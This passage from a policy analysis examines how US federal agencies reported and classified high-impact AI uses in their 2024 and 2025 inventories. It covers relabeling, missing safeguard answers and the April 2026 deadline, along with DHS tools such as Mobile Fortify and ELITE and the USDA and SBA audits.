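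In 2024, agencies marked individual inventory entries that matched one of 19 common uses of commercial AI tools. For 2025, they reported on 20 such uses in a separate file, with one answer per use for the whole agency. The Trade Commission's public list, for example, gives a yes or no for each use, the name of the product and a range for the number of licenses or users, such as "1-100".

This format gives little detail about the most widely used AI in government. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the commercial file named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no questions about what data employees put into it or who checks the output. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

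The commercial figures are also a poor guide to growth. The share of agencies that reported using AI to summarize long reports rose from 39% to 87%. Some of that increase is surely real, but ticking one box for a whole agency is also much easier than writing up each use.

### Following the same uses from 2024 to 2025

The totals can't show whether agencies gave the same systems milder labels under the new rules. To find out, Das and colleagues had to link entries between the two years themselves, because the 2024 public file has no identifiers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one.

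Agencies have identifiers for their use cases. OMB asks for them in each submission and forbids agencies to reuse a retired use case's number. But in both 2024 and 2025, it let agencies delete the identifier column from their public lists. It is hard to see why, since a serial number reveals nothing sensitive and would save outsiders most of the work of matching entries across years.

The researchers compared entries only within the same agency. They first paired entries whose titles were identical or, in a few cases, started with the same long phrase, which produced 1,162 pairs. They then scored the remaining possible pairs for similarity, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau at 8%, and used an algorithm to pick the best one-to-one matches. Das reviewed 186 candidates and accepted 170. One rejected pair was "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment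 Tool", which have similar names but different descriptions.

The study linked 1,332 uses across the two inventories, or 62% of the 2024 entries and 37% of the 2025 entries. An unlinked entry may be new or discontinued, but it may also be an old use that an agency renamed, merged or split. No standard set of correct matches exists to test the method against. The study also relies on what agencies wrote about their systems, so it can't show how staff use them.

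The table shows how Das and colleagues found that labels changed.

| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 | 272 |
| Neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |
| Blank or other | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Agencies kept 84% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses in the top category. Brookings got almost the same result with a simpler method. It matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name and found that 85% of the flagged uses, 175 in all, became high-impact. The two analyses draw on the same inventories, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on how Das and colleagues matched the entries.

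In the Das study, 44 flagged uses left the top category, and agencies no longer had to answer the safeguard questions for them. Of these, 28 moved directly to "not high-impact", a label that requires no written reason, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. Brookings counted 32 downgrades, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded tools triage threats at FBI field offices.

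Fewer uses moved up to high-impact. Das and colleagues found 13 that had previously been in neither category, and Brookings found eight, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. A larger group of 44 uses went from neither category to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The inventory became more informative about these uses because this label comes with a published reason. In 2024, agencies had to publish their decisions to rebut a presumption in a separate list.

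These links cover only 249 of the 445 high-impact uses. The other 196 have no known counterpart in 2024, so it is impossible to say whether agencies would have flagged them under the old rules.

Among the linked entries, 543 uses were in development or acquisition in 2024. A year later, only 75 of them were in full operation, and agencies had retired 128.

Another study, *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, 2026), tried to follow systems across different kinds of public record. According to Das and colleagues, it matched inventory entries from 2024 and 2025 and compared the inventory with notices about government systems that hold records on individuals and with agencies' requests for approval to collect information from the public. Lurie and colleagues encountered the same lack of lasting identifiers. They also found that the records differ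 in how finely they divide up a system, and that an annual inventory makes it hard to follow changes during the year.

### The reasons for "determined not"

Agencies across the government placed 110 uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not" category and gave a reason for 109 of them. There are only 69 different wordings among those reasons, mostly because Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries.

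One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people. The Justice Department described its outputs identically in both years but changed its label from rights-impacting to "determined not". The department left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

Some agencies gave more specific reasons that were still inadequate. Customs and Border Protection said that facial matching at airline check-in was "an option for travelers, not a requirement", which is relevant to consent but not to whether the match is a principal basis for a decision. Several Energy Department entries said that the impact "has not been determined" because the system was still in development. That may well be true, but in that case the department should not have used a label that means it has made a determination.

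Uses that moved directly to "not high-impact" can be even harder to understand. Veterans Affairs classed two entries for Vivid ultrasound scanners as both rights- and safety-impacting in 2024. It described their output the same way in 2025, but labeled only the Vivid iq high-impact and did not explain the difference.

### Answers gained at Justice and lost at Veterans Affairs

Das and colleagues also checked whether agencies' answers became more complete. They compared a question only when an agency had to answer it for the same use in both years, so questions OMB had dropped did not count as missing answers. Most of the changes came from two departments.

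One inventory question is whether a use involves personally identifiable information held by the agency. Of the 485 linked uses that needed an answer in both years, 102 had one only in 2025 and 90 had one only in 2024. Justice accounts for 100 of the 102, having left the question blank for every use in 2024. Veterans Affairs accounts for 76 of the 90, having answered for nearly all its uses in 2024 and none in 2025. The same two departments account for most of the changes in whether agencies described the data behind each system, with Justice adding 105 of the 140 new descriptions and Veterans Affairs dropping 34 of the 46 that were lost.

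The 2025 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score at Veterans Affairs, for example, omits details that the 2024 entry included. In 2024, the department said that the system used medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history, among other data. It also listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model. In 2025, it left the questions about data, demographic factors and personal information blank. Nothing in the 2025 entry suggests that the system had changed.

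Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that she was "a little disappointed" by the 2025 release for this reason. She said that Veterans Affairs might be taking as much care as before and just publishing less about it, but that the missing detail gave her less confidence.

Some of the filled-in answers are also uninformative. The share of answers about demographic variables left blank fell from 58% to 35% across the government, but the number of entries that named any such variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Some agencies wrote only that their use of demographic data complied with the law. The Interior Department changed most of its answers about whether its systems had an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. About 75% of its answers were "yes" in 2024, and 88% were "no" in 2025. Interior may have started reading the question differently, since the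 approval often belongs to a larger system that includes the AI.

The comparison is much weaker for the safeguards themselves, because only 26 linked uses had to answer the question about impact assessments in both years. Nine of them had an answer in 2024 but not in 2025, and none had one only in 2025. The sample is too small to say much about the government as a whole.

The study used OMB's consolidated file as of April 2026, and agencies have revised their own lists since then. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers about safeguards for most of its high-impact uses, so some blanks in OMB's file are out of date.

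## Were the required safeguards in place by April 2026?

Some agencies said they had safeguards in place for all their high-impact AI by the April 3, 2026, deadline. But Justice and Homeland Security, two of the three departments with the most high-impact uses, had published no update showing whether they had met it.

The broadest evidence comes from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table separates what agencies said from what they published.

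| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What it published by mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards are in place | One high-impact use, with the safeguard questions added |
| Veterans Affairs | It has complied | Answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others no longer deployed |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use has proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress; independent review not complete |
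| State | It has decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | It has not had to end any use | An inventory without risk levels |
| EPA | It is still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified; its one deployed high-impact use lacks some safeguards |
| Energy | No response | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified |
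| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No response | No update |

Veterans Affairs matters most here because it has almost half of the government's high-impact uses. It filled in nine fields on safeguards for each of its 90 deployed uses, which include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. But agencies can answer "in progress" in many of the fields, so a completed form does not prove that the safeguards are complete. The department also moved four uses out of deployment. Those no longer need the safeguards, and the department met OMB's requirements for them if it really stopped using the tools.

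The Labor Department has only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personally identifiable information. A spokesperson said the department had paused or discontinued anything that fell short of the standards.

NASA's and the State Department's statements to reporters are harder to believe, because the agencies' own inventories don't fully support them. M-25-21 requires both monitoring and an independent review, though NASA may have judged that unfinished monitoring was good enough.

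The Energy Department removed two uses from the high-impact category, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA removed one, a records management system. These may well be sensible corrections, since an office assistant isn't obviously high-impact. But they also freed the agencies from the required safeguards for these uses just as the deadline arrived.

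Justice's silence was more serious than Health and Human Services', because Justice has far more high-impact uses. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, nine of these are the FBI's, including facial recognition and automatic vehicle identification. The FBI had not finished the impact assessments when Justice published its 2025 inventory, and other parts of the department said theirs were also in progress. Justice also said it had withheld some information under existing laws and policies.

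Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its survey. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept the shutdown as "an excuse for not meeting legal obligations", because the department had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, under the Biden memorandum. Later in April, Anex-Ries's One-Year Retrospective on M-25-21 (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2026) summed up the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed reduced resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure, and found that inconsistent reporting and unclear risk classifications made real effects hard to assess.

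### A waiver that may excuse nothing

An agency could also waive a requirement it could not meet. In the fall of 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a procedure for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one.

By April 2026, the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. Under independent review, the department wrote: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." Yet the department also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need an independent review. Perhaps the department changed the label after filling in the form.

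Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and would be worth watching as a sign of how well agencies were managing risk. But waivers may stay rare, because relabeling a use is often easier than justifying a waiver every year.

### Homeland Security before the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026. It labeled 51 of its active uses high-impact, 108 not high-impact and 46 presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted all 238 entries, including inactive ones, and found 55 high-impact, 134 not high-impact and 49 presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Those 49 are nearly half of the 110 entries with that label across the government.

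The **Mobile Fortify** app helps ICE officers identify people in the field. An officer uses it to capture a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which submits it to government matching systems. The officer then sees possible matches, along with biographic information. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the public first learned of the app in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails.

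ICE labeled the app high-impact and had used it since May 20, 2025. Eight months later, DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry showed that ICE had completed none of the safeguards. ICE answered "in progress" on testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, a fail-safe, appeals and user feedback. Its answer on operator training was about monitoring protocols and was apparently copied from the previous question. ICE also had not yet identified the app's potential impacts.

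MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that congressional Democrats had asked ICE whether anyone tested the app before deployment. The entry only partly answers that question. ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, which CBP owns, and referred readers to CBP's separate entry.

Agencies had until April to comply with M-25-21, so ICE was not violating it in January. But testing can hardly count as "pre-deployment" after officers have used a tool for eight months. A wrong match can also have serious consequences. Hendrix cites 404 Media's report that the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid, although ICE had described its results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

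From April 3, DHS had to stop using the app unless it had put the safeguards in place or granted waivers. In April, FedScoop still described the app as in use, and the department had published no update.

**ELITE** (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is a tool from the data analysis company Palantir that ICE has used since June 2025. It uses large language models to extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers then decide which leads to act on.

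DHS presumed ELITE was high-impact but determined that it was not. In its *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry, DHS argued that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions depend on the full investigation. It therefore concluded that the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects individuals.

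404 Media's *'ELITE'*, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a more powerful tool. The article reports that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, shows a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

Both descriptions could be accurate if the AI only extracts the addresses and ordinary software draws the map. Still, an address can determine which home officers visit, and DHS wrote in the same entry that the tool gives officers "higher-quality leads". The department's argument depends on how carefully officers check each address. Because of the label, DHS did not have to publish testing or monitoring information that might help outsiders judge this.

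DHS did label the **Hurricane Score**, ICE's estimate of how likely a person is to abscond, as high-impact. In its January *Hurricane Score* entry, the department wrote that officers consider the score "along with many other factors" when they review how closely to supervise someone, which is much like its argument for exempting ELITE.

The department also reported more safeguards for the Hurricane Score than for Mobile Fortify. The model, which ICE trained on closed cases, scores each person from 1 to 5 using sex, age and other information. The department said it had completed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training. It considered a fail-safe inapplicable. For appeals, it chose the standard answer that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled them out, without specifying which of the three applied.

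Experts criticized the number of "determined not" labels as soon as the inventory came out. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications and the lack of safeguards were "jarring to see". For most of its "determined not" uses, DHS gave the same kind of reason as for ELITE, that the AI only supported a decision.

### The July update

DHS published its updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing information on safeguards for high-impact uses. Anex-Ries said there were still "pretty big questions about what was happening between April and July", because DHS should have stopped any noncompliant use by April 3. The July inventory does not show whether the safeguards existed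 in April.

Some of the changes removed information. CBP moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Omitting the reason clearly breached M-25-21. Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the tool's entry perhaps the most troubling, because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

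DHS did explain the same change for the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Bowman thought every downgrade should come with at least a written reason like this.

ICE returned its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool to pilot status, although DHS reported that it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had been "in progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. ICE gave no reason for the change, so the public can't tell whether the agency cut back its use of the tool or only changed the label.

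The update also corrected the January inventory, which had listed ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services as not yet deployed. In July, ICE reported that the tool had been running since June 2025. Bowman praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But he objected that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before disclosing this in the public inventory. This is worse than a blank field, because anyone relying on the January list would have believed the tool was not in use.

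DHS retired four uses, including ICE's résumé screener and the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended, and noted that similar predictive models had caused major controversies in other countries. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water. The January list had called the tool a pilot, but it had been operational since September 2024.

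DHS deleted a fifth use, AskTSA, from the list. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had used it since December 2024 to sort travelers' questions and summarize their concerns for human agents. OMB normally requires a retired use to stay on the list for another year, so DHS should have explained the deletion.

Only one use was raised to high-impact, a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine that went live on June 11. Bowman said that in this case "the inventory got more honest". But DHS marked an appeals process as not applicable, and Bowman worried that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or denied travel.

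Despite these objections, Bowman said DHS deserved credit for revisiting its inventory "rather than just letting it gather dust for a year". Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt, because the public should know sooner about much of what happens between annual lists. Comparing two versions only six months apart revealed the translation tool and the missing justification.

### What auditors found

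Inventories and statements to reporters are agencies' own accounts. Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked for the documents supporting those accounts and found that many did not exist.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), dated May 12, reports that the department met the requirement to publish an inventory every year but not the April 3 deadline for safeguards. The inspectors examined the 82 operational uses in the 2024 inventory and could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own AI once a year.

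They then selected eight uses that might be high-impact, judging by their descriptions, and asked for the paperwork showing how the department had classified them. The department's chief information office had not performed or documented the required reviews. A missing high-impact label at USDA therefore did not necessarily mean that anyone had considered whether the use was high-impact. Because the eight cases were chosen deliberately, they can't show how many of the 82 uses are high-impact.

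USDA had also put 73 of the 82 uses into operation without the security authorization to operate that its rules require. Its Office of Inspector General concluded that the department had prioritized AI adoption over security and governance. The department accepted all four recommendations. It promised to use OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use by the end of September 2026 and to check all technology purchases for AI.

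The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a similar problem. In April, it had identified no high-impact uses. Five months later, its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them. According to Bracken, the inspector general believed that the agency's unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so even if the managers were right, the agency still owed the public a written justification.

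GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May, explains why the SBA took so long to publish an inventory. Officials said that from 2021 to 2023 they believed they had nothing to report, but the agency had been using machine learning against pandemic loan fraud since 2021. Officials had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. In 2024, the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials could not tell auditors why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left.

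The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and later started seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, which make up its first public list. GAO found that the SBA still had no policies to ensure that it would meet the reporting requirements. GAO recommended that the agency adopt some, and the agency agreed.

Even an agency that follows OMB's rules closely may miss some risks to privacy. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, auditors convened 12 experts and compared OMB's guidance with ten of the challenges they had identified. The guidance fully addressed only two: improving the skills of federal staff and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections. It also did not specify the known privacy risks agencies should consider, such as AI's ability to identify people by combining anonymous data sets.

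GAO recommended that OMB give examples of these risks and address the remaining eight challenges. Its requests included guidance on covering AI in privacy impact assessments, including how to tell the public that a system uses their personal information, MeriTalk reported. OMB did not comment on the draft. GAO's Marisol Cruz Cain later said OMB had not told the auditors whether it would adopt the recommendations, according to MeriTalk.
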